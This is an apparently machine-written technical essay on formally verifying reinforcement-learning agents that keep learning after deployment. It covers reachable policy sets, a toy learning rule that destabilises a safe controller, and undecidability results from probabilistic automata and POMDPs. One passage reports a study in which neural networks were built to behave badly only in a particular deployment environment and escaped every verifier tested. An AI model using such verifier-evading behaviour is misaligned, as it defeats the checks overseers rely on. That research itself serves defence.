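# Verifying every policy a learning rule can reach

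## The learner and its environment as one system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets a stated requirement, called its specification. Engineers developed it for things that stay the same once built, such as circuits, network protocols and flight software. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour in response to a numerical reward. Such an agent can keep learning after deployment, in which case the agent running a few hours later is no longer the one that was verified.

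Most deployed agents avoid the problem because their developers switch the learning off. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix". Developers train a policy (the rule that gives the agent's action from what it has observed), freeze it for use, and retrain when its performance drops. The programs that beat human champions at Go and Dota 2 worked this way. Some large systems are exceptions. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model and collect the user feedback that trains the next one. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching algorithm that updates itself from the outcomes of its own matches. Its engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the global rollout they ran experiments that alternated between policies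 in production. Those experiments gave evidence about the policies that ran, but they did not prove anything about the policies that came later.

A policy's parameters, usually written θ, are the stored numbers (weights, table entries, gains) that fix its behaviour. A safety proof about a frozen policy shows that an agent acting with one particular θ stays safe from every starting situation in some set. Once an update changes θ, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the agent that is running. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot can stop being safe because a few learned gains changed, even though the structure of its controller stayed the same. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) draws a consequence for regulation, that certifying a pre-deployment snapshot suits these systems poorly.

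Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that deployed agents should never learn by pointing out that frozen policies fail too, because the environment changes. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, the frozen policy fails as friction builds up, while the learner copes. This is a good reply, since a proof about a frozen policy also depends on assumptions about the environment, but it shows only that freezing has drawbacks. Having both adaptation and a proof requires a theorem about the learner and its environment together.

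### Putting the learner into the state

The standard model of making decisions when outcomes are random is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a transition function P that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and a reward function. In an MDP the agent sees the full state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it receives only observations that depend on the state, so a good policy generally has to use the history of observations or a summary of it. Both models describe the world and treat the policy as something separate to be chosen. Neither includes the learning rule (also called the update rule), which computes new parameters from the old ones and new experience.

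The remedy is to enlarge the state until it holds everything that influences what happens next. Write the joint state as

z = (s, θ, m, D)

where s is the state of the environment, θ the parameters, m the optimiser state (running averages of past gradients, step sizes, counters) and D the stored data, including the latest observation. One step of the joint system then goes as follows.

1. Act. The agent draws an action a from its current policy π_θ, given what D holds.
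2. Observe. The environment moves to a new state s′ with the probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The agent receives an observation and a reward, and adds them to its store, which becomes D′.
3. Update. The learning rule U computes (θ′, m′) = U(θ, m, D′).

The whole step, T, produces the new joint state z′ = (s′, θ′, m′, D′). T stays the same even as the policy changes, so a theorem about T continues to hold while the system runs.

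Leaving out m and D is usually wrong because θ alone does not determine what can come next. Two learners with identical parameters but different running averages will compute different updates from the same experience. The step size also matters if the learner tunes it. As for stored data, *DoppelVet* (2026), on checking agents that modify themselves, counts skills, memories and prompts along with learned parameters as the agent's persistent state. It writes the state's evolution as s_{t+1} = F(s_t, u_t), where u_t is the update at round t. A bad item that the agent keeps can affect both later actions and later updates.

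Mathematicians who study learning algorithms as random processes already treat the parameters and the environment's state as a single pair. In *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024), the environment's transition probabilities depend on the current parameters, and the parameters change in response to the environment. The paper also assumes that the parameters never leave a bounded set, which a safety proof would often have to establish. Two control papers take the same approach, although their parameters mostly describe the plant and its surroundings, whereas θ here belongs to the learner. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats changeable features of a system and its surroundings as "virtual states" and computes safety for all their values in advance, so the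 running system only has to look up the answer. *Formal Methods for Adaptive Control of Dynamical Systems* (2017) builds finite models by partitioning the state space and the parameter space together.

### A learner that wrecks a safe policy

A system with one number for the world and one for the learner is enough to show what can go wrong. Let the environment be a quantity x that grows by half at each step if left alone, and let the agent push against it in proportion to its size, with gain θ. The environment then obeys

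x′ = (1.5 − θ)x

and for any constant gain strictly between 0.5 and 2.5 the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so x dies away. The learning rule raises the gain whenever x is away from zero:

θ′ = θ + 0.1x²

This looks reasonable. If x is large, the agent is evidently not pushing hard enough and should push harder. Learning nearly stops once x is near zero.

The system starts at x = 10 with θ = 0.6, and the size of x must never exceed 10. The current policy meets this requirement because it multiplies x by 0.9 at every step. With learning switched on, the run looks like this.

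| Step | x, policy frozen | x, policy learning | θ, policy learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 8.1 | −81.9 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 7.29 | about 1,409 | about 689 |
| 4 | 6.56 | about −969,000 | about 199,000 |

A single update raises the gain from 0.6 to 10.6, far above the ceiling of 2.5. The agent now overshoots zero by a factor of 9.1, and the larger x produces a larger update, which in turn makes x larger still. The proof about the first policy was correct, and at step 1 the state of the environment even looks better than before. The failure comes from the coupling between the learner and its environment, so studying the policy or the environment alone would not reveal it.

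Control theorists know this learning rule well, and in continuous time it works. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give the argument. Take dx/dt = (a − k)x, with a gain k that grows as dk/dt = x². The rate of change of x² is 2(a − k)x², which equals 2(a − k) times the rate of change of k. Integrating from the starting values x₀ and k₀ gives

x² = x₀² + 2a(k − k₀) − (k² − k₀²)

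The left side cannot be negative, but the −k² term would make the right side negative if k grew without limit. So k must stay bounded, and it follows that x tends to zero. This holds from every starting point and for every a, and the controller does not need the value of a.

The rule in the example fails because its time step is fixed. *A Unified Approach to High-Gain Adaptive Controllers* (Gravagne, Davis and DaCunha, 2009) recounts Owens's result that evenly spaced sampling does not in general allow this kind of controller to stabilise a linear system. For systems with one input and one output, the product of the sampling step, the gain and the system's own amplification must stay below 2. With the other two factors at 1, a gain of 10.6 is more than five times the limit. So a proof about an idealised learner can fail for its digital implementation, even when the learner is very simple.

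### Representable, reachable and visited policies

The failure also depends on the starting values. With the same rule, starting from x = 1 and θ = 0.6, the gain rises gradually through 0.7 and 0.78 and settles just below 0.88, while x goes to zero. Any claim about the policies this learner can produce must therefore specify the starting values and the experience that the assumptions allow.

The reachable set of the joint system is the smallest set of joint states that contains every allowed start and is closed under the step T, meaning that it also contains every joint state that can follow one of its members. The reachable parameter set consists of the values of θ that occur in these joint states. We can build the reachable set in rounds, beginning with the allowed starts and adding in each round every joint state one step from those already included. This process ends if there are finitely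 many joint states, but otherwise it may go on forever.

A simpler definition leaves out the environment's state. Fix a set E of possible experiences, and take the smallest set of parameters that contains the starting θ and is closed under an update on any experience in E. This set is easier to work with, but it can be much larger than the set the joint system can reach. In the example, suppose we know only that x lies between −1 and 1 at every step. Each update then adds between 0 and 0.1 to the gain, and the updates can continue indefinitely, so the closed set contains every gain from 0.6 upward. When the joint system starts at x = 1, the gain never reaches 0.88, because successful learning shrinks x, and so shrinks later updates. The simpler definition doesn't include this effect.

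Three sets of policies are easy to confuse. A representable policy is one that some setting of the parameters gives. A reachable policy is one that the learning rule can arrive at from the given start under some allowed experience. The visited policies are those that one actual run passes through. In the example, every real number is a representable gain. If θ starts at 0.6 and x can be anywhere from 0 to 10, no gain below 0.6 is reachable, since updates never lower θ, while every gain from 0.6 to 10.6 is reachable in a single update. One run visits only one of these gains at that step. Testing samples the visited policies. Trying to prove every representable policy safe is nearly always hopeless, because some setting of the weights gives a terrible policy. Even the toy network that Behdin and colleagues use to illustrate a policy set, with 32 units, one input and one output, has a 64-dimensional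 parameter space that certainly contains bad policies. A proof needs to cover the reachable set, but proving each reachable policy safe separately is not enough. A policy that is safe from the original starting states may be unsafe from the state in which an earlier policy left the world, so the proof has to follow the joint state of the learner and environment as the policy changes.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives the most careful account of these ideas. It starts with a set of base policies, the "agent basis", which might be all the weight settings of a given network. A learning rule is a function σ that takes the history of actions and observations so far and selects a base policy. Behdin and colleagues let it select a probability distribution over policies, which covers learners that use random numbers. A basis "generates"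 a set of agents in an environment if, for each agent, there is a learning rule whose selections match that agent's behaviour on every history that can occur there. In these terms, the basis is the set of representable policies. The reachable policies are those that σ selects across all the histories that can occur, and the visited policies are those it selects along a single history.

Abel and colleagues use "reaches" differently from its sense in verification, where a policy is reachable if the learner can pass through it, even for one step. In their sense, an agent "sometimes reaches" a basis if there is some possible history after which it behaves like one fixed base policy forever, and "never reaches" it if no such history exists. By this exact definition, the scalar learner never reaches the basis of constant gains, even from x = 1, because its gain keeps rising by ever smaller amounts.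 It does reach the basis under a looser variant they mention, where coming close to a base policy is enough. For a safety proof, the settling point is often the least important part of the run, since the damage may happen earlier. Abel and colleagues also prove that whether an agent ever settles is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly.

Another important result in the paper is that every agent, in every environment, has infinitely many bases that generate it but do not contain it.

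Seen from outside, a learner is always a single function from histories to action probabilities. Whether its policy changed or a fixed policy remembered more therefore depends on how one describes the agent. Either description works for verification, because the joint state includes both the parameters and the memory.

### What the specification has to settle

A claim that the learner stays safe can't be proved until it specifies which environments it covers. An example from Berger and colleagues shows how much the environment can matter. Their continuous-time controller settles from every start. When they add a bounded disturbance that tends to 3, the state still goes to zero, but the gain at time t becomes 3((1 + t)^(1/3) − 1), which grows without limit and reaches 27 by time 999. The reachable parameter set is therefore bounded in one environment and unbounded in a neighbouring one, under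 the same learning rule and from the same start.

A proof can cover every stream of experience that the assumptions permit, or only streams that are likely under some distribution. Covering every permitted stream protects against an adversary who chooses the learner's examples, but it makes the reachable sets much larger, as the results for gains of 0.6 and above showed. Covering only likely streams gives smaller sets, but the guarantee is then only as good as the assumed distribution.

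A specification can also either forbid unsafe states outright or only require them to be rare. With unbounded noise, an outright ban may be unattainable. If bell-shaped noise is added to x in the scalar example, starting from x = 1, every gain above 0.7 becomes reachable with some probability, however small the noise. One can then prove only a bound on that probability. The length of the run also matters, because a small chance of failure per step adds up over a long deployment, and a guarantee for a thousand updates may not extend to the next thousand. Abel and colleagues list similar choices as ways to vary their own definitions: all histories or only realisable ones, finite or infinite length, certainty or high probability, and exact or approximate.

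A last choice is whether the requirement applies to states or to policies. We could require that x stay within bounds, or that every reachable gain be safe if kept forever. A learner can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. A gain of 2.6 would be unsafe if kept forever, since it multiplies x by −1.1 at each step, but a learner that uses it for one step and then corrects itself may still keep x within bounds.

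### Invariants, over-approximations and what a verifier promises

Once the specification is in place, safety becomes a reachability problem, which means determining whether any run of the system can get from a given set of starting states to a set of unsafe states. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan distinguish problems with a finite time horizon from those with an infinite one, which are harder. They also explain why simulation is a poor substitute for reachability analysis. In one small system, only 6 of 5,000 random runs entered a particular mode of operation, and they have met realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

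The main tool for proving safety over an infinite horizon is the invariant, a set of states that contains the start and that no step leaves. If an invariant contains no unsafe state, the system is safe forever, by induction on the number of steps. For the frozen policy in the example, the set of all x from −10 to 10 is an invariant because it contains the start and each step multiplies x by 0.9, which keeps x within the set. An invariant is a certificate, a proof of safety that others can check without repeating the search that found it. With learning switched on, any invariant must contain the start (10, 0.6), its successor (9, 10.6), and the state after that, (−81.9, 18.7), which is unsafe. So no invariant can prove this learner safe from this start, although changing the update rule can make such a proof possible.

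Exact reachable sets can seldom be computed, so verifiers generally use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach those states. Chen and Sankaranarayanan illustrate this with two versions of an insulin pump's control algorithm. The analysis proves that one version keeps the patient's blood glucose below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. It cannot prove this for the other version, though that version may also do so.

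A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define a complete verifier as one that never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only when there is one. They add termination, the requirement that the method finish in finitely many steps. Over-approximation keeps soundness but gives up completeness. This is usually the right trade for safety, because a false alarm wastes effort while a false assurance may do much more harm. No verifier can be sound, complete and guaranteed to terminate for joint systems in general, because the underlying question is undecidable.

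A verifier is also sound only relative to its model of the system. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that neural network verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks round. In double precision with a common rounding mode, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0 from left to right, but to 1 if 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is computed first. They built networks that exploit such differences to behave badly only in a particular deployment environment, and every verifier they tested missed this behavior. They studied networks that no longer learn. A learner seems more exposed because it also rounds during each update and carries the result into the next, so the step T in a proof should be the update the machine actually computes, including rounding.

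### The NASA memorandum of 2017

For some time, the accepted view was that nobody could do this sort of proof in advance. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA technical memorandum by van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), states that conventional verification assumes a fixed algorithm, so it suits learners whose training ends before deployment. For a learner that keeps training after deployment, the memorandum says static verification (proof before the system runs) "makes little sense" because each change invalidates the earlier work, so verification would have to happen at runtime.

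Van Wesel and Goodloe's example is an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift. It chooses between shifting up, shifting down and staying put, and sometimes picks at random to explore. Some requirements are simple, such as never shifting down from first gear. After each update, a checker can confirm that none of the changed table entries now leads to a forbidden shift. That check doesn't cover random exploration, so they suggest intercepting illegal actions as well. Keeping the engine below 6,000 revolutions per minute is harder because it depends on how the car responds, so they settle for a probabilistic guarantee. With a model of the car, perhaps itself learned, one might show that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 1 in 100,000.

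The objection is correct about proofs for a single policy but does not apply to proofs about the joint step, and the memorandum itself contains most of the reasoning needed to show this. Van Wesel and Goodloe accept that engineers can prove some properties of a learning algorithm, such as convergence, offline for arbitrary data. They also argue by induction that if the specification holds at the start of learning and every change is valid, it still holds after any number of changes. They meant each change to be checked as it occurs, but if someone can show beforehand that every update the rule could make is valid, the same induction works before the system is switched on.

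*SafeAdapt* (2026) computes a region of parameter space in which every policy meets the safety specification of the original task. The paper describes this as the first such certificate that holds while a reinforcement learner adapts to a new task. The guarantee is deterministic for finite or discretised problems, provided the agent always takes the action it rates highest and one can evaluate which actions are unsafe.

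## Undecidability inherited from partial observation

No algorithm can decide for every joint system whether the learner will stay safe, partly because the agent cannot see the state of some environments. This obstacle exists even without learning. The underlying theorem, from 1969, concerns a simple machine that changes state at random as it reads a string of letters. A short construction turns that machine into an environment for a learning agent.

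### Probabilistic automata and the emptiness problem

A probabilistic finite automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of letters, called a word, from left to right. Each letter σ has a table M_σ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j on reading σ. A distribution p gives the probabilities of the starting states. Some states count as accepting, and the automaton accepts a word if it is in one of them when the word ends. Write f for the column of numbers with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The probability of accepting the word σ₁σ₂…σₘ is then

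pᵀ M_σ₁ M_σ₂ … M_σₘ f

The emptiness problem asks, for a threshold λ, whether any word has an acceptance probability above λ.

Consider a small automaton with two states and a single letter, "wait", adapted from an example in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024). The automaton starts in s₀. Each "wait" moves it from s₀ to the accepting state s₁ with probability ½, and it never leaves s₁. It therefore accepts a word of n waits with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. For λ = 0.99 the answer is yes, and the shortest word that shows this has seven letters and is accepted with probability 127/128. The search is easy because there is only one word of each length and the acceptance probability always rises with length. With several letters, the number of words grows exponentially with length, and a word with a low acceptance probability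 may have an extension with a high one.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives three proofs that the problem is undecidable for every fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1, whether the acceptance probability must be above λ or at least λ. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the first proof in 1969. The literature nearly always credits the theorem to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 monograph includes it, though Paz himself credited Nasu and Honda.

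Despite the undecidability, a program can find a word whose acceptance probability exceeds the threshold whenever one exists, by trying all words in order of length and computing each probability exactly. If no such word exists, the program runs forever. The construction below treats "accepting" as "unsafe", so a verifier can always find a violation if one exists, given enough time, but no verifier can confirm safety in every case where it holds.

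Even a small automaton can make the question undecidable. A follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024), constructs a single automaton with seven states and six letters for which the question is undecidable at λ = 1/7. Only the starting distribution varies. For a verifier, this is an environment with seven hidden states and fully known dynamics, where only the uncertainty about the initial state changes from one case to the next.

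### How coin flips can check a computation

The proof in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 1989) matters most for safety because it also rules out approximate answers. It starts from a two-counter machine, a computer with a finite program and two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether it will halt. For each machine, the proof builds an automaton that accepts some word with high probability if the machine halts and accepts every word with low probability if it does not.

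The word records the machine's run. At each step it lists both counters, with 5, for example, written as five identical symbols. A finite automaton can easily check that the record follows the program, but it cannot check that a counter was copied correctly from one step to the next, because that requires comparing two arbitrarily long rows of symbols with a fixed amount of memory.

Rote explains how randomness fills the gap. Suppose the two rows have lengths i and j. While reading them the automaton flips four fair coins:

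- the red coin twice for each symbol in the first row;
- the orange coin twice for each symbol in the second row;
- the blue coin and the green coin once each for every symbol in both rows.

It stores only whether each coin has come up heads every time so far and the remainder of i − j on division by 12. If i = j, all four coins get 2i flips, so at least one of red and orange is as likely to come up all heads as at least one of blue and green. If i − j is not a multiple of 12, the nonzero remainder reveals the error. If i − j is a nonzero multiple of 12, either red or orange gets at most i + j − 12 flips, while blue and green get i + j each. The chance that at least one of red and orange comes up all heads is then at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times the chance for blue and green.

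The automaton records "different" if the remainder exposes an error or if only the red and orange pair has an unbroken run. It records "same" if the remainder is zero and only the blue and green pair has an unbroken run. Usually neither condition holds, and the comparison is inconclusive.

Checking a full record takes many comparisons. The automaton counts the record as correct if every comparison gives "same", counts it as incorrect if every comparison gives "different", and ignores it otherwise. For a true record, these two verdicts are equally likely. A single false step makes "incorrect" at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct". Definite verdicts are very rare, so the word repeats the record many times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" verdict, unless ten "incorrect" verdicts come first. With a true record, ten "incorrect" verdicts come first with probability 1/1,024, so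 enough repetitions push the acceptance probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, no true record exists, and the automaton accepts any given word with probability at most 0.01.

Rote estimates the number of repetitions at about 5 × 4^(m²) for a run of m steps, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for a ten-step run. No deployed agent will ever take that many actions, which is a fair reason not to read too much into the theorem. Verifying the agent only for a stated number of steps makes the question decidable, because there are finitely many action sequences, but it remains hard. For POMDPs with a finite horizon, deciding whether some policy achieves a given total reward is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast on all instances.

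### From the automaton to a learning agent

Take any probabilistic automaton and build a POMDP from it as follows.

1. The hidden states are the automaton's states plus two permanent ones, "unsafe" and "safe".
2. The actions are the automaton's letters plus one extra action, "stop".
3. Taking the action σ moves the hidden state with the probabilities in M_σ.
4. Taking "stop" sends every accepting state to "unsafe" and every other state of the automaton to "safe".
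5. The agent receives the same observation whatever happens, so acting tells it nothing.

Asadi and colleagues call an environment with this last property a blind MDP.

Suppose a learner's parameters θ hold a finite list of letters, empty at the start, and its policy plays the list in order and then stops. Each item of experience, such as a user's feedback, is a letter that the learning rule appends to the list. If all the experience arrives before the agent starts to act, the reachable policies correspond exactly to the finite words. The policy for a word w ends in "unsafe" with the same probability that the automaton accepts w, since "stop" leads to "unsafe" exactly when the hidden state is accepting. So some reachable policy is unsafe with probability above λ if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. An algorithm that settled this safety question for every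 such learner would solve the emptiness problem, which no algorithm can do.

In the waiting example, the initial policy stops immediately and is perfectly safe. After seven items of feedback, the policy is unsafe with probability 0.992.

This learner has unlimited storage, but the problem is also undecidable for a learner with hardly any. Suppose θ holds a single action, which an item of feedback replaces before every step. There are then only finitely many policies, each of which repeats one action forever. If the starting state is not accepting, every policy is perfectly safe when kept forever, because repeating a letter never triggers "stop" and stopping at once is harmless. But a stream of feedback can spell out any word and then "stop". Deciding whether some stream makes the joint system unsafe with probability above λ is therefore the emptiness problem again, even though the joint system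 has finitely many states, because the unlimited sequence now comes from the feedback instead of the parameters.

The variant depends on the stream being fixed without knowledge of the hidden state. If whoever supplies the feedback can see that state and react to it, the joint system becomes an ordinary MDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest probability of reaching a given set of states in an MDP is computable in polynomial time. An adversary who sees the hidden state can do at least as much damage as one who doesn't, so this probability is an upper bound on the one we want. The bound can be loose, though. If the hidden state is the result of a fair coin flip and the unsafe event is guessing it correctly, the true probability is ½ and the bound is 1.

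Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extended the automaton theorem to POMDPs without a fixed time limit. They proved that it is undecidable whether a good enough policy exists when the objective is total reward (discounted or not), average reward, or avoiding a set of states.

### Unknown dynamics as a hidden state

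A blind environment is less contrived than it may seem. Many reinforcement learners see the state of their environment, but they usually do not know the transition function P, and we can treat the unknown P as a hidden state too.

Suppose P is one of k candidates P₁, …, P_k, and let b(i) be the probability, on the evidence so far, that P_i is the true one. The index i joins the state as a part that the agent can't observe. When action a in state s leads to s′, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities

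b′(i) = b(i) P_i(s′ | s, a) / Σ_j b(j) P_j(s′ | s, a)

For example, suppose a robot's floor is either dry, with a 10% chance of slipping at each step, or wet, with a 50% chance, and both are equally likely at first. One slip raises the probability of a wet floor to 5/6, and a second raises it to 25/26. The pair (s, b) contains everything relevant to the next decision, so it can serve as the state of a new MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. (The usual version allows a continuous range of transition functions and summarises the evidence by counting observed transitions.) A policy for this MDP is a fixed function of s and b, but it can still make the robot walk more carefully after it slips.

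This link is useful for verification because any learner, seen from outside, is one of the POMDP's history-dependent policies. The largest probability with which any such policy reaches an unsafe state is therefore an upper bound for every learning rule. The bound is pessimistic, since it also covers learners that seek out harm. It may also be uncomputable, because the construction from automata applies in full when the environment has hidden parts that change at random. This problem is less severe when only the transition function is hidden, since that function never changes.

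### Approximate, certain and impossible

The undecidability comes from the exact threshold for discounted rewards, but not for the plain probability of reaching an unsafe state. That problem stays undecidable even for an engineer who doesn't care whether the probability of an accident is 0.0100 or 0.0101. For any small ε, one can adjust the constants in the coin-flipping proof so that the automaton either accepts some word with probability at least 1 − ε or accepts every word with probability at most ε. No algorithm can decide which case holds, even given a guarantee that one of them does. An algorithm that could approximate the largest probability to within, say, 0.1 would distinguish these cases, so no such algorithm exists.

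The value-1 problem asks whether words exist with acceptance probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that this is also undecidable. *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) includes the result in its list of impossibility results. In the waiting example, the probabilities 1 − 2⁻ⁿ approach 1 without ever reaching it. By contrast, whether a single policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1 is decidable, though deciding it can take exponential time. The undecidable question is the more worrying one for safety, because a learner that can reach policies 99.9% likely to cause harm is hardly better than one that can reach a policy certain to cause it.

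The question becomes easy at the other extreme, where the requirement is that no policy has any chance of reaching the unsafe state. The sizes of the probabilities then no longer matter. A verifier can draw an arrow from one hidden state to another whenever some action can cause that move, and search for a path from a possible starting state to the unsafe one. If a path exists, an agent that takes the actions along it in order has some chance of reaching the unsafe state; otherwise no policy can reach it, however it was learned. The search takes time roughly proportional to the number of arrows.

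This test rejects almost every realistic system. In Rote's seven-state automaton, every entry of every table is positive, so any state can follow any other in a single step and the search always reports danger. The test works well where something physically or logically blocks the harm, such as when the harm would require an action that the software does not offer.

### Discounting

Much of reinforcement learning multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ below 1. If the agent receives a single "reward" of 1 for entering the unsafe state, and γ = 0.99, then anything that happens after step 459 contributes less than 0.01. Exploring all histories up to that length therefore gives the largest discounted value to within 0.01. The same reasoning works for any accuracy and any γ below 1. Fijalkow and colleagues remark that the remaining difficulty is scale.

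Madani and colleagues proved that the exact question is still undecidable. If the true value equals the threshold, a verifier can keep tightening its upper and lower bounds on the value without ever determining whether it is above the threshold. This hardly matters in practice, since the verifier can refuse to certify anything whose value is close to the threshold.

A larger problem is that a discounted value is generally not the probability of an accident. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, show that discounting can underestimate the probability of reaching a target by an arbitrarily large amount. If a policy reaches the target with probability p after n steps, its discounted value is γⁿp. With γ = 0.99, an agent certain to cause an accident at step 1,000 would get a value of about 0.00004.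 The method also reports an upper bound on the value, which people could easily mistake for an upper bound on the probability. Discounting at this rate is legitimate in one case, when the agent actually has a 1% chance of being switched off for good before each step. Then γᵗ is the chance that it is still running at step t, and the discounted value is the true probability of an accident.

### The largest and the smallest probability

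So far we have considered the largest probability of reaching the unsafe state under any policy, but we can also ask for the smallest. Both are easy to compute in an ordinary MDP. Bertrand and colleagues show that in a POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the smallest probability to any accuracy, although no algorithm can do the same for the largest.

Their algorithm works with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the hidden states given what the agent has seen. It follows all possible sequences of actions and observations from the starting belief. It stops following a branch when the agent is in the unsafe state, or when the belief gives probability at least 1 − ε to a set of states from which some policy can avoid harm forever. Stopping at such a belief introduces an error of at most ε. At any other belief, every policy has at least a fixed chance β of reaching the unsafe state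 within a fixed number of steps. Nearly all the probability therefore ends up in stopped branches, and the calculation can finish.

In one example, the agent assigns probability (3ⁿ − 1)/(3ⁿ + 1) to being in a harmless state after n identical signals. This probability rises with each signal but never reaches 1. With ε = 1/8, the algorithm stops at the third signal, when the probability is 26/28.

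No such argument works for the largest probability. A policy aimed at harm can delay its decisive action for any length of time, and a longer delay may always raise the probability of harm, so a verifier can never safely stop looking.

Unfortunately, the number we can compute only tells a designer how safe an agent in this environment could be, given ideal behaviour. Certifying a learner that might arrive at any policy requires the largest probability instead. The computable number also takes a lot of computation. With four hidden states, ε = 0.01 and no transition probability below 0.0025, the formula for β in the proof gives about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁴, so the proof guarantees that the algorithm finishes but gives no useful bound on its running time.

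Verification tools compute lower and upper bounds on the largest probability. Exploring more of the possible beliefs improves the lower bound, and simplified models of the beliefs give upper bounds. Ho and colleagues improve both together by directing the search towards beliefs where the bounds are far apart, and their method beat existing ones in nearly all cases on their benchmarks. Only the upper bound can prove safety, and the undecidability theorem doesn't prevent its use for this. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that the upper bound will eventually become low enough for every safe agent.

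### Limited memory

The constructions above need action sequences of unlimited length, and a policy with little memory cannot carry out most such sequences. Asadi and colleagues study policies with a fixed number of memory states, whose actions depend only on the current memory state and the latest observation. A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are quick to check but no known method finds them quickly in all cases. The existential theory of the reals, in the last row of the table, is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

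| Question about reaching a target | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can one policy reach it with probability 1? | Decidable in exponential time | NP-complete |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| Can a policy reach it with probability at least λ? | Undecidable | As hard as the existential theory of the reals |

The last row is decidable because a policy with a fixed memory has a fixed number of action probabilities. We can treat these as unknowns and write the chance of reaching the target in terms of them, which turns the threshold question into a question about polynomials.

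The NP-completeness result in the middle row is new in their paper, and the waiting example shows a difficulty in proving it. A memoryless policy that stops with probability ε at each step and otherwise waits reaches the target with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is 0.980 for ε = 0.01 and 0.998 for ε = 0.001. The limit of these policies never stops and reaches the target with probability 0, so a checker that looked only at the limiting policy would miss the danger. Asadi and colleagues instead give each action a rank k and let the policy choose it with probability proportional to εᵏ. In the example, "wait" has rank 0 and "stop" has rank 1. A list of ranks is short and quick to check, so the problem is in NP.

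Which memory counts depends on whether the agent learns while it acts. If developers freeze each learned policy and start it afresh, only the policy's own memory counts, and a result about all policies with that much memory covers everything the learning rule could produce. If the agent learns while it acts, its parameters are memory too. Even a toy network with 64 parameters of 32 bits each has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible settings, too many to call its memory small in any useful sense. Limiting the learner's memory also does not help if an arbitrary stream of feedback can supply the sequence instead, as the variant with one stored action showed.

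### Hidden states that cannot be lost

Fijalkow and colleagues restrict the environment rather than the policy. They call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, but once an agent knows the state, it can always work out the next one, and the number of states it considers possible never grows. They prove that, for this class, an algorithm can approximate to any accuracy the largest probability of reaching a target.

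Their algorithm also explores a tree of beliefs, and the difficulty is again an agent that waits forever. Such an agent may stay within some group of possible states for a long time. If the probabilities of its observations there depend on the hidden state, the agent can learn from repeated observations which states are the real candidates, to any desired confidence, and the algorithm can split the belief accordingly. If the observations do not help distinguish the states, only finitely many beliefs can arise while the agent stays there, and the algorithm can handle them one by one. In either case the upper and lower bounds meet.

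The waiting automaton is not in this class, because "wait" may or may not move the hidden state and the agent sees the same thing either way. An unknown MDP with a prior over finitely many candidate transition functions does belong, because the agent sees the ordinary state and the index of the true function never changes. For the robot on its dry or wet floor, an algorithm can therefore approximate the worst that any learning rule could do.

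The condition concerns how the environment changes. A robot joint with an unknown but constant amount of friction satisfies it, and so does one whose friction rises by a known amount at each step. If rust builds up at random and the sensors do not reveal each increase, the condition fails and the approximation theorem no longer applies. The result therefore does not cover environments with this kind of unseen drift, which are a main reason to keep an agent learning after deployment.

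## Learning rules that can carry out any computation

Undecidability can come from the learning rule as well as from hidden state. If each update can perform one step of a computation, predicting where learning leads is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do. A verifier may then have no general method for deciding whether a learner stays safe, even if the environment is deterministic, fully observable and known exactly.

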